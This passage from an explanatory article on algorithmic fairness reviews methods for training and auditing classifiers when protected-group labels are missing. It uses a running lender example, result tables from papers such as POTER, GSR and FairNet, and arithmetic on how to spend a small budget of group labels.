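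The model is a variational autoencoder, which has two networks. The encoder estimates a person's group, target label and some other hidden traits from the features, and the decoder reconstructs the features from those estimates. Both networks train on everyone, so people without group labels still help the model learn what each group looks like. But the model can reconstruct the features equally well with the two groups' names swapped. To prevent this, Jiang and colleagues add a prior, a starting assumption about the answers. In their example, the prior for a man gives a weight of 0.5 to "male", 0.1 to "female" and 0.4 to no answer.

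The model was tested on Adult, with gender and then race as the group, and on 50,000 CelebA pictures, with "attractive" as the target and gender as the group. In these tests, 25 percent of the target labels were hidden. Group labels were hidden at different rates in the two groups, with 40 percent hidden in one and 80 percent in the other, or 20 and 40 percent, or 10 and 20 percent.

For MFD and FairHSIC, a separate classifier filled in the missing groups and targets. FairRF, another comparison method, uses a related feature, here age, in place of the group. The table gives the sum of the two equalized odds gaps, in percentage points, for the highest and lowest hiding rates.

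| Task | Group labels hidden | Fair-SS-VAE | Same method, true groups | MFD | FairHSIC | FairRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 40% / 80% | 10.4 | 4.2 | 14.0 | 12.6 | 12.1 |
| Adult, gender | 10% / 20% | 4.5 | 4.2 | 8.0 | 8.5 | 4.0 |
| Adult, race | 40% / 80% | 3.3 | 1.9 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Adult, race | 10% / 20% | 1.9 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| CelebA, gender | 40% / 80% | 10.3 | 5.5 | 25.2 | 34.8 | not tested |
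| CelebA, gender | 10% / 20% | 6.0 | 5.5 | 8.8 | 26.3 | not tested |

Accuracy differs by less than one point within each Adult row and by at most 1.6 points on CelebA, so Fair-SS-VAE achieves its smaller gaps without losing much accuracy. Its lead is largest on CelebA when the most labels are hidden. On Adult, FairRF does as well as Fair-SS-VAE when few labels are missing.

These results don't show that the improvement comes from learning separate disclosure rates. It could also come from the way Fair-SS-VAE keeps its guesses as probabilities and stops the penalty from changing them, and Jiang and colleagues report no version with a single disclosure rate for both groups. Replacing the model's guesses with random groups raised the gap on Adult from 10.4 to 15.1 points, but this shows only that the guesses are useful.

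The learned rates are rough estimates. On average, the model correctly identified which group withheld its labels more often in all nine combinations of task and hiding rate. But when the true rates were 20 and 40 percent, it estimated 32 and 35 percent for gender on Adult, and 8 and 44 percent on CelebA.

Jiang and colleagues hid labels at random within each group, which matches their model's assumption. For the applicants who answered after hearing the decision, the model would learn a single response rate for all of group 1, although its approved and refused members answer at very different rates. The experiments also left labels on at least 20 percent of each group, so they don't cover a ratio of 10 percent.

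### Labels from another population or period

A bank may have group labels for its mortgage customers and none for its credit card customers. *Fair Transfer Learning with Missing Protected Attributes* (Coston, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2019) studies a similar case, in which a company enters a new market. The company knows outcomes only in the old market, and it has group labels in only one of the two. The usual remedy for the difference between markets is to give more weight to people in the old market whose features are common in the new one. This assumes that people with the same features have the same chance of each outcome in both markets.

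If the group labels come from the old market, the first method changes these weights as little as possible until the groups have similar rates of positive outcomes. If the labels come from the new market, the second method trains a classifier, measures the gap between the groups' average scores in that market, adjusts the old market's weights to reduce the gap, and repeats.

One test predicted health costs, moving from people with below-median incomes to everyone else. It used four groups defined by race and gender. The other test used data modelled on a lender's records to predict loan repayment in two East African countries, with four groups defined by age and gender. The gap is the largest difference in average score between any two groups, in percentage points.

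| Training | Health costs: AUC | Health costs: gap | Loans: AUC | Loans: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old market, no adjustment | 0.799 | 18.9 | 0.642 | 2.5 |
| Weights for the new market only | 0.786 | 12.3 | 0.639 | 2.7 |
| Weights for fairness only | 0.799 | 11.5 | 0.640 | 2.5 |
| Both, group labels from old market | 0.788 | 9.7 | 0.630 | 1.5 |
| Both, group labels from new market | 0.708 | 1.4 | 0.639 | 1.8 |

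Combining the two adjustments gave smaller gaps than either alone. The 1.4 points for health costs came from a deliberately strong fairness setting that greatly reduced accuracy, so we can't tell from the table which market's labels are more useful. Weighting also can't add people who are missing from the old data. For example, few students have mortgages, and the bank can give those few more weight but can't add others. *Fair Classification under Covariate Shift and Missing Protected Attribute* (2022) combined such weights with features related to the missing group, and found the result hardly better than removing those features.

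FairDA, the adversarial method, similarly transfers group information from one population to another, such as from people under 24 to older people or from earlier online comments to later ones. Its theoretical analysis allows the groups' shares to differ between the two populations but assumes that members of each group look the same in both.

Sometimes whole records are missing, not only group labels. The lender's 20,000 closed loans exclude everyone it refused, and complete ethnicity labels for the borrowers wouldn't fix that. Goel, Amayuelas and colleagues (2020), in *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness*, prove that error rates calculated from such records are generally wrong for the full set of applicants, however many records there are. In one of their tests on COMPAS, a method that enforced demographic parity had a gap of 2.3 points on the incomplete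 training data and 26.5 points in the opposite direction on the test data.

### What can the lender check?

The lender can first compare applicants who answered with those who didn't. In the example with 200 applicants, it approved 70 percent of those who answered and 40 percent of those who didn't. If disclosure depended only on group, the applicants who didn't answer would be a mix of two groups with approval rates of about 60 and 80 percent, so their combined rate would fall between the two. Their actual rate is well below that range, so disclosure must depend on something besides group, unless the gap is due to chance.

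If disclosure depends only on group, the lender can estimate the disclosure rates without outside data. Suppose the group classifier assigns 80 percent of labelled group 1 members and 20 percent of labelled group 0 members to group 1. Among the 16,000 silent borrowers, it assigns 53.75 percent to group 1. If a share s of them belongs to group 1, then 0.8s + 0.2(1 − s) = 0.5375, so s is 56.25 percent, or 9,000 people. The disclosure rates are then 1,000 out of 10,000 for group 1 and 3,000 out of 10,000 for group 0. If disclosure also depends on the outcome, the lender can repeat the calculation separately for each outcome.

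This calculation works only if people who didn't report their group resemble the members of the same group who did. Goel and colleagues cite a general result that nobody can recover the distribution of a variable whose own value causes it to be missing, and this assumption gets around that limit. The calculation also needs a good group classifier. If the two percentages were 55 and 45 instead of 80 and 20, an error of one point in the share assigned to group 1 would change the estimate of s by ten points.

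No test can confirm that labels are missing at random, because it would require knowing the groups of the people who didn't answer. *Some performance considerations when using multi-armed bandit algorithms* makes the same point about filling in missing outcomes, and recommends checking how far the results depend on the assumption. A common check is to repeat the analysis while handling the missing cases differently. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026), a company's evaluation of its own software for approving medical treatment, compared keeping "Unknown" as a category with excluding those records. The conclusions for sex, age and socioeconomic status didn't change, while the estimates for race became more variable. Such agreement is only mildly reassuring, since neither method shows which groups the unknown patients belong to.

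Without assuming anything about the unlabeled applicants, the lender can still calculate a range for the gap between groups. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) calculates such a range from separate incomplete datasets by considering every complete dataset consistent with them. For the 200 applicants, assigning the unlabeled ones to groups in the most extreme ways puts group 1 anywhere from 41 points behind to 62 points ahead. If the lender knew from another source that each group had 100 applicants, the range would narrow to between 30 points behind and 50 ahead, which still wouldn't show which group is ahead.

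*Co-designing for Compliance* recommends combining such bounds with a sensitivity analysis, which shows how strong the dependence would have to be to change the conclusion. If approved members of group 1 answer twice as often as refused members, the group's true approval rate is 67 percent. If they answer three times as often, it is 57 percent. Group 1's apparent advantage disappears at a ratio of about 2.7, provided that disclosure in group 0 doesn't depend on the decision. The lender can't learn the actual ratio from its records, but could learn it from a follow-up survey of refused applicants.

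## How should a small budget of group labels be spent?

A lender that pays for a follow-up survey can choose whom to ask and how to use the answers. Group labels can be used to calculate the fairness penalty, train the group classifier, choose settings such as λ and the confidence threshold τ, or test the finished model. The same label can be used for both the penalty and the group classifier, as in plain pseudo-labelling. But a label that has influenced the model or its settings can no longer be used to test the model independently.

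### The test can use up the whole budget

Suppose the lender wants to measure the gap in approval rates among borrowers who repaid, with a 95 percent interval of ±3 points. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side. If both groups' rates are near 80 percent, the number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × (1.96 / 0.03)² ≈ 1,370

With two groups, the lender needs labels for 2,740 people who repaid. That is more than its 2,000 labels, so none are left for training. If 55 percent of borrowers repay, the lender would have to label about 5,000 borrowers to find that many, even with groups of equal size.

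The next table covers both outcomes, for a test set split equally among the four combinations of group and outcome.

| Labels used for testing | People per combination | 95 percent interval | Left for training and tuning, out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 100 | ±11.1 points | 1,600 |
| 1,000 | 250 | ±7.0 points | 1,000 |
| 2,000 | 500 | ±5.0 points | none |
| 5,480 | 1,370 | ±3.0 points | 3,480 too few |

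With 1,000 test labels, the lender would almost certainly notice a gap of 20 points, but it couldn't show that a gap was below 5 points. On a task with twelve combinations, like UTKFace's, a margin of error of ±3 points would require about 16,400 labelled faces, or four fifths of the size of the training set.

The ratios in published experiments usually leave out the group labels used for testing. Jung and colleagues hid some of the group labels in the training data but tested on fully labelled images. At a ratio of 10 percent on UTKFace, they had 2,081 group labels for training and apparently another 1,200 for testing.

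Cross-validation lets the lender use every label for both training and testing. The lender divides its 2,000 labelled borrowers into five parts and trains five times, each time leaving out one part and testing on it. The resulting interval is nearly as narrow as with 2,000 separate test labels. However, the result describes the average of the five models, not the model the lender will use. The lender also has to choose λ and τ again in each round without using the part it left out.

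### Dividing the rest between tuning and training

Tuning needs more labels than one might expect. With 500 labels over four combinations, a measured gap has a standard error of about 5 points. If the lender tried ten values of λ, all ten models had a true gap of 15 points, and the measurement errors were independent, the smallest measured gap would average about 7 points. The lender would pick a model by luck and believe it had halved the gap.

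In practice the illusion is smaller because the ten models are tested on the same borrowers. If two models disagree about 10 percent of the people in each combination, the difference between their gaps has a standard error of about 4 points. The lender can tell two settings apart only if their gaps differ by roughly 8 points or more, so it makes more sense to try a few widely spaced values of λ than a fine grid.

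The group classifier gets most of its benefit from the first labels, at least when the group is easy to see. On CelebA, Zhou and colleagues trained a detector for blond people that found 76 percent of them with 163 labels, 90 percent with ten times as many, and 94 percent with a hundred times as many. Labels for a partial penalty lose value more slowly, because the noise in the penalty halves each time the number of labels quadruples.

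A defensible split of 2,000 labels might be 1,000 for testing, 400 for tuning and 600 for training the group classifier. This is a judgement based on the arithmetic above, not an experimental result. If the features barely predict the group, as in the law school records, the 600 labels would be more useful in a partial penalty.

### Training without any group labels

Some methods train without group labels by giving more weight to badly predicted examples, which may come from a neglected group. Using one of these methods would leave all 2,000 labels for tuning and testing.

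*Distributionally robust optimization*, which Hashimoto and co-authors applied to fairness in 2018, protects any sufficiently large group without using group labels. One version minimizes the average loss over the 10 percent of examples with the highest loss. No group that makes up at least 10 percent of the data can have a higher average loss than these examples, so reducing their loss limits the loss of every such group.

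*Adversarially reweighted learning* (Lahoti et al., 2020) trains a second network to set the weights. This network takes each example's features and target label as input and is trained to raise the classifier's loss. It can only give high weights to regions it can identify from those inputs, so it is less likely to give them to scattered hard cases.

*Just Train Twice* (Liu and co-authors, 2021) is simpler. The developer trains an ordinary model, collects the training examples it gets wrong, repeats them many times in a new training set, and trains a second model on that set.

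A wrong target label also produces a high loss, so methods that emphasize high-loss examples can emphasize mislabeled ones. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, compile results on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. Just Train Twice had a worst-group accuracy of 84.6 percent with the original target labels, 56.5 percent after 10 percent of them were randomly flipped, and 2.7 percent after 30 percent were flipped. This is a concern for work with COMPAS, where target labels based on arrest records may be wrong.

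These methods also usually need group labels for tuning. Just Train Twice, for example, requires choosing how long to train the first model and how many times to repeat the examples it gets wrong. Developers normally choose the settings with the best worst-group accuracy on a group-labelled validation set. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, tuned without those labels, using the accuracy of the worst target class instead. On GRACE, a registry of patients with acute coronary disease, plain training had a worst-group accuracy of 93.3 percent, and several robust methods, including Just Train Twice, scored substantially lower.

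Their own method, MARLA, corrects the classifier only along the few directions in its features where errors concentrate. Under the same rule, it beat plain training by 0.9 points on GRACE and by 6.1 points on a set of intensive-care records. The gain on GRACE is small enough that a developer might reasonably have kept the plainly trained model.

### What a small labelled set can add

Other methods also use a small group-labelled set in training. *Spread Spurious Attribute* (SSA), by Nam and co-authors, uses a group classifier to assign pseudo-labels and combines each one with the target label to form groups. It then applies Group DRO, the version of distributionally robust optimization that takes group labels as input and minimizes the loss on the worst group.

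In *last-layer retraining*, the developer refits only the network's final layer, using labelled data with equal numbers of examples from each group. The method relies on the finding that an ordinary network often learns useful features for every group but combines them badly.

Jo and colleagues compare several such methods with their own, POTER. In the table, a "group" is a combination of target and attribute. On CelebA, the target is blond hair and the attribute is gender, so blond men are one group. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy.

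| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | none | 62.6 / 97.3 | 47.7 / 94.9 |
| Just Train Twice | tuning | 83.8 / 89.3 | 81.5 / 88.1 |
| SSA | group classifier, tuning | 89.0 / 92.2 | 89.8 / 92.8 |
| POTER | reference set, tuning | 90.9 / 92.7 | 90.4 / 91.2 |
| Group DRO | all training data, tuning | 90.6 / 92.7 | 89.3 / 92.6 |

SSA and POTER match Group DRO without any group labels on the training data. Every method in the table trades some average accuracy for higher accuracy on the worst group. The labelled sets aren't always small. POTER's reference set on CelebA has 8,717 pictures, over four times the lender's budget.

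POTER uses the labelled set as a picture of what the training data should have looked like. On Waterbirds it works as follows:

1. Take the 599 validation pictures that break the usual pattern (landbirds on water and waterbirds on land) as the reference set.
2. Convert all pictures to features with a network trained on general photographs.
3. Within each bird type, find the cheapest way to transform the distribution of training pictures into that of the reference pictures, where the cost depends on distance between features. Mathematicians call this an optimal transport problem.
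4. Read off a number f for each training picture, which tells how much the total cost would rise if that picture had more weight.
5. Give each picture a weight proportional to exp(−f / T), where a smaller T makes the weights more unequal, and train once with these weights.

On average, waterbirds on land received 10.2 times the weight they would have in plain training, and landbirds on land received 0.3 times. Weights based only on distance to the nearest reference pictures did much worse, with a worst-group accuracy of 76.7 percent. Many near-identical training pictures can all lie close to one reference picture, whereas in the transport problem they have to share that picture's weight.

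Jo and colleagues then cut the reference set to about 60 pictures, and worst-group accuracy fell only from 90.9 to 89.8 percent. But they left the other settings unchanged, and they normally tune the model by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, so the experiment apparently still used group labels on all of that set's roughly 1,200 pictures. The result therefore doesn't show that 60 group labels were enough.

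A version with no group annotations, which used the entire validation set as the reference and chose settings by average accuracy, reached 89.3 percent. Jo and colleagues attribute part of this success to the validation set's relatively balanced groups. That balance is a form of group information, because someone had to know the backgrounds to create it. If a lender drew a random validation set from its own records, the set would have the same imbalance as the training data, and matching the two would change very little.

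Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, also use labelled examples to set the weights of unlabelled ones. Their method, GSR, trains an ordinary network on 90 percent of the training data and then refits its last layer on the other 10 percent. For each example i in that 10 percent, it calculates how a little more weight would change the loss on the group-labelled set:

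influence of i = − (gradient of labelled-set loss) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of i's loss)

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how the last layer responds when the example weights change. GSR raises the weights of examples that would help the groups with high losses, refits the last layer, and repeats. The calculation would take a great deal of computation for a whole network, but it is feasible and exact for one layer with a suitable penalty on large coefficients.

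Across four datasets, GSR's worst-group accuracy averaged 82.5 percent, compared with 81.5 percent for last-layer retraining with the same labels and 82.0 percent for Group DRO with labels on all the training data. On CelebA, GSR was less accurate than last-layer retraining, at 87.0 percent compared with 88.3 percent. A version of GSR without H averaged 79.4 percent across the four datasets.

GSR spends half of its group labels on setting weights and half on choosing the model. Qiao and colleagues found that using the same labels for both easily leads to overfitting, even though the labelled examples never train the classifier directly. A developer who counts only the labels used to set weights will therefore underestimate how many labels are needed.

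When tuning, developers often choose the best version of a network before refitting its last layer, so they may discard one with good features but a poor last layer. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) refits the last layer of every candidate before comparing them. Together with a new way of training the features, this raised average worst-group accuracy to 87.0 percent, from 83.9 percent for the best competing method with the same access to group labels.

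### Does a better worst group mean a smaller gap?

Pang, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fairness Without Harm* that robust optimization isn't designed to equalize losses between groups, so the gap can still widen, as in the lender example in the opening section.

When groups are combinations of target and attribute, however, worst-group accuracy puts a ceiling on ΔM. POTER's worst combination on CelebA has an accuracy of 90.4 percent. All the others lie between 90.4 and 100, so ΔM can't exceed 9.6 points. For plain training, the ceiling is 52.3 points. The ceiling is useful only on tasks where high accuracy is possible. On COMPAS, where the models are right about 65 percent of the time, it would be 35 points or more.

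Zhou and colleagues measured the equalized odds gap on CelebA, with gender as the target and blond hair as the group. Their comparison includes FairNet with full, partial and no group labels.

| Method | Group labels in training | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | none | 95.8 | 77.9 | 10.6 |
| FairNet | none | 95.8 | 82.3 | 7.3 |
| Last-layer retraining | some | 94.3 | 86.0 | 7.7 |
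| FairNet | some | 95.9 | 86.5 | 5.6 |
| Group DRO | all | 94.0 | 87.4 | 4.7 |
| FairNet | all | 95.9 | 88.2 | 3.8 |

All of these methods narrow the gap, and Group DRO more than halves it. But the methods rank differently on the two measures. Last-layer retraining does much better than FairNet without labels on the worst group, yet its gap is slightly larger. The lender also can't use the version of FairNet in the last row, because it needs each new person's group to make a prediction.

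Without group labels, FairNet treats people with unusual features as the likely minority. In a separate test, this outlier detector flagged 74 percent of the blond people and 8 percent of the others, almost matching the detector trained on 163 labels. The first 163 group labels therefore helped very little on this task. This result depends on the minority having unusual features. If half of the borrowers are women, for example, a typical woman's application won't be an outlier. Zhou and colleagues also describe choosing the detector's threshold from its hit and false-alarm rates. Calculating those rates requires group labels, so the version without labels may have benefited from some indirectly.

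Demographic parity doesn't reliably improve along with equalized odds. On HateXplain, a collection of posts labelled for hate speech, Zhou and colleagues corrected a small language model for race and then for gender. The equalized odds gap for gender fell from 11.3 to 7.4 points, but the demographic parity gap grew from 7.4 to 12.9. With a larger model, the equalized odds gap fell by a similar amount and the parity gap stayed at 7.6. A developer who has to meet a parity target would do better to penalize that gap than to rely on a robust method to close it.

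### Which people should the lender ask?

A random sample is the safest choice because it represents everyone and needs no correction, but it wastes labels when one group is small. Suppose group 1 makes up 10 percent of the 18,000 borrowers without a label, and approval rates are near 80 percent. A random sample of 1,000 would include about 100 members of group 1, and the interval on the gap in approval rates would be about ±8 points. A sample with 500 from each group would narrow it to about ±5 points.

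Before the lender knows borrowers' groups, it can use predicted groups to choose whom to ask. A classifier that recognizes 90 percent of each group would place 3,240 borrowers in group 1, half of them correctly. If the lender asks 500 people from each predicted group and everyone answers, it finds about 256 members of group 1 instead of 100.

These people aren't typical of their group, because the sample favours those whose group is easy to guess from their forms. To correct for this, the lender has to weight each person by the inverse of their chance of selection, counting each person from guessed group 1 as 6.5 people and each person from guessed group 0 as 29.5. The unequal weights lose some precision, but the interval still shrinks to about ±6 points.

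An active strategy chooses which individual examples to label, usually those whose group the group classifier is least certain about. This should improve the classifier's accuracy, but how its errors are distributed also matters. Awasthi and four co-authors showed in 2021 that a fixed number of wrong guesses can distort the measured gap between groups less when they fall mostly on one group. Some uncertain examples, like the badly lit faces in UTKFace, are also uninformative.

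To measure a gap, sampling theory suggests that, other things equal, the lender should select people with probability proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the estimated chance of belonging to group 1. The lender would then weight the answers to correct for the unequal chances of selection. Someone with a 50 percent chance of belonging to group 1 would be 2.3 times as likely to get the survey as someone with a 95 percent chance. Everyone has some chance of being selected unless their estimate is exactly 0 or 1, so the survey can still catch estimates that are confident but wrong.

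Buying group labels is a different decision from buying target labels. Pang and colleagues address the second. Their method, Fair Influential Sampling, starts with a trained model, a pool of examples without target labels, and a small validation set with group labels. It guesses each new example's target label and estimates what one step of training on that example would do to the validation gap:

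change in fairness loss ≈ − (learning rate) × (gradient of new example's loss) · (gradient of fairness loss on validation set)

A similar formula estimates the effect on accuracy. The method discards examples expected to harm fairness or accuracy, obtains the true target labels of those expected to improve fairness most, and continues ordinary training on them. If validation accuracy drops too far, it rejects the update. Only the validation set needs group labels.

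Pang and colleagues conclude that well-chosen new data can improve both fairness and accuracy, whereas training on a fixed dataset would force a choice between them. The FairFace experiment supports this conclusion, since extra age-labelled photographs reduced the gap without any fairness method. An annotator can give a photograph a target label in a few seconds. The lender may have to make a loan to get a target label, because it can only learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid by lending the money.

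### Auditing with guesses and a few real labels

An auditor with very few group labels may use guesses instead. In the United States, a common method is to guess a person's race from their surname, sometimes their first name, and the racial make-up of their neighbourhood. Federal agencies relied on such guesses in a series of car-loan cases that began in 2013.

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested this on about 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race. They assigned each voter the average monthly car insurance premium for that person's postal area, age and gender, then estimated in dollars how much more each group paid than White voters. The middle column shows the estimates that would result if wrong guesses about race only mixed the groups together.

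| Group | Stated race | Mixing alone | Guessed race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |

Misclassifying voters mixes the groups, which shrinks every gap between their averages. About 22 percent of the voters the method guessed were Black were White, which lowered that group's average excess from $2.66 to $2.08. The method also placed 140,072 Black voters in the White group, which, together with its other errors, raised that group's average by $0.37. The measured gap therefore fell from $2.66 to $1.71.

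But the gap with guessed race was $3.42, almost 30 percent larger than the real one. Both the guess and the premium depend on where a person lives. A Black voter in a mostly White area with cheap insurance is more likely to be guessed White, which leaves the guessed Black group with a larger share of people from expensive areas. This effect, also seen in the example of the rich and poor neighbourhoods, may be stronger here than in a real audit because these premiums don't vary with a person's driving record or credit.

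Stated and guessed race still gave different estimates after Xin and colleagues controlled for age, gender, and local income, poverty and unemployment. The gap for Black voters was $1.74 with stated race and $2.27 with guessed race. An auditor who had only the guesses couldn't have known whether $2.27 was too high or too low.

A few real labels can settle this if the auditor combines them with the guesses. In *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, Gao and Gronsbell (2026) developed such a method for the reverse problem, where everyone's group is known but most outcomes are missing. They audited a model that detects depression from hospital discharge summaries, using 872 patients whom doctors had labelled and another 28,766 with no label.

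Within each racial group, the method uses the labelled patients to predict depression from the model's score, its final decision, and details such as age and insurance. It then uses these predictions to fill in the unlabelled patients' outcomes and averages over those patients. Always including the score and the decision as predictors keeps the estimated gap accurate in large samples, even if the prediction formula is wrong. In this audit, the method reduced the variance of the estimated gaps by at least 43.5 percent, so it would need about 44 percent fewer labels for the same precision.

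An older method without this safeguard relies on the relation between score and outcome having a particular shape. In one simulation where that shape was wrong, its 95 percent intervals contained the true gap only about 70 percent of the time with 400 labels. With 1,000 labels, the figure fell below 40 percent because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value.

The lender can use the same idea for missing group labels. Suppose the group classifier gives approved borrowers an average 44 percent chance of belonging to group 1. Among approved borrowers with a real label, its average is 45 percent, but 50 percent belong to group 1. The guesses are 5 points too low on average, so the lender corrects the 44 percent to 49 percent. The lender repeats this for refused borrowers, then uses the two shares to calculate each group's approval rate. Gao and Gronsbell describe a related family of methods,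 prediction-powered inference, that also uses predictions on unlabelled data to make estimates more precise.

How much this helps depends on the guesses. Take two equal groups with the same approval rate, 400 labels and 18,000 borrowers without one.

| Correct guesses | The 400 labels are worth |
|---|---|
| 60% | about 420 |
| 80% | about 620 |
| 90% | about 1,070 |

With guesses that are 80 percent accurate and approval rates near 50 percent, the standard error of the gap falls from 5 to 4 points. Correcting the guessed gap by its multiplier would give a standard error of about 2 points, but only if wrong guesses were unrelated to the classifier's decisions. The new correction doesn't need that assumption, because it uses the labelled borrowers to measure the errors separately among approved and refused people. But those borrowers must be a random sample, or one with known chances of selection.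 The 2,000 who volunteered their ethnicity are neither, so the lender would learn more from a few hundred answers to a well-designed survey with a high response rate.
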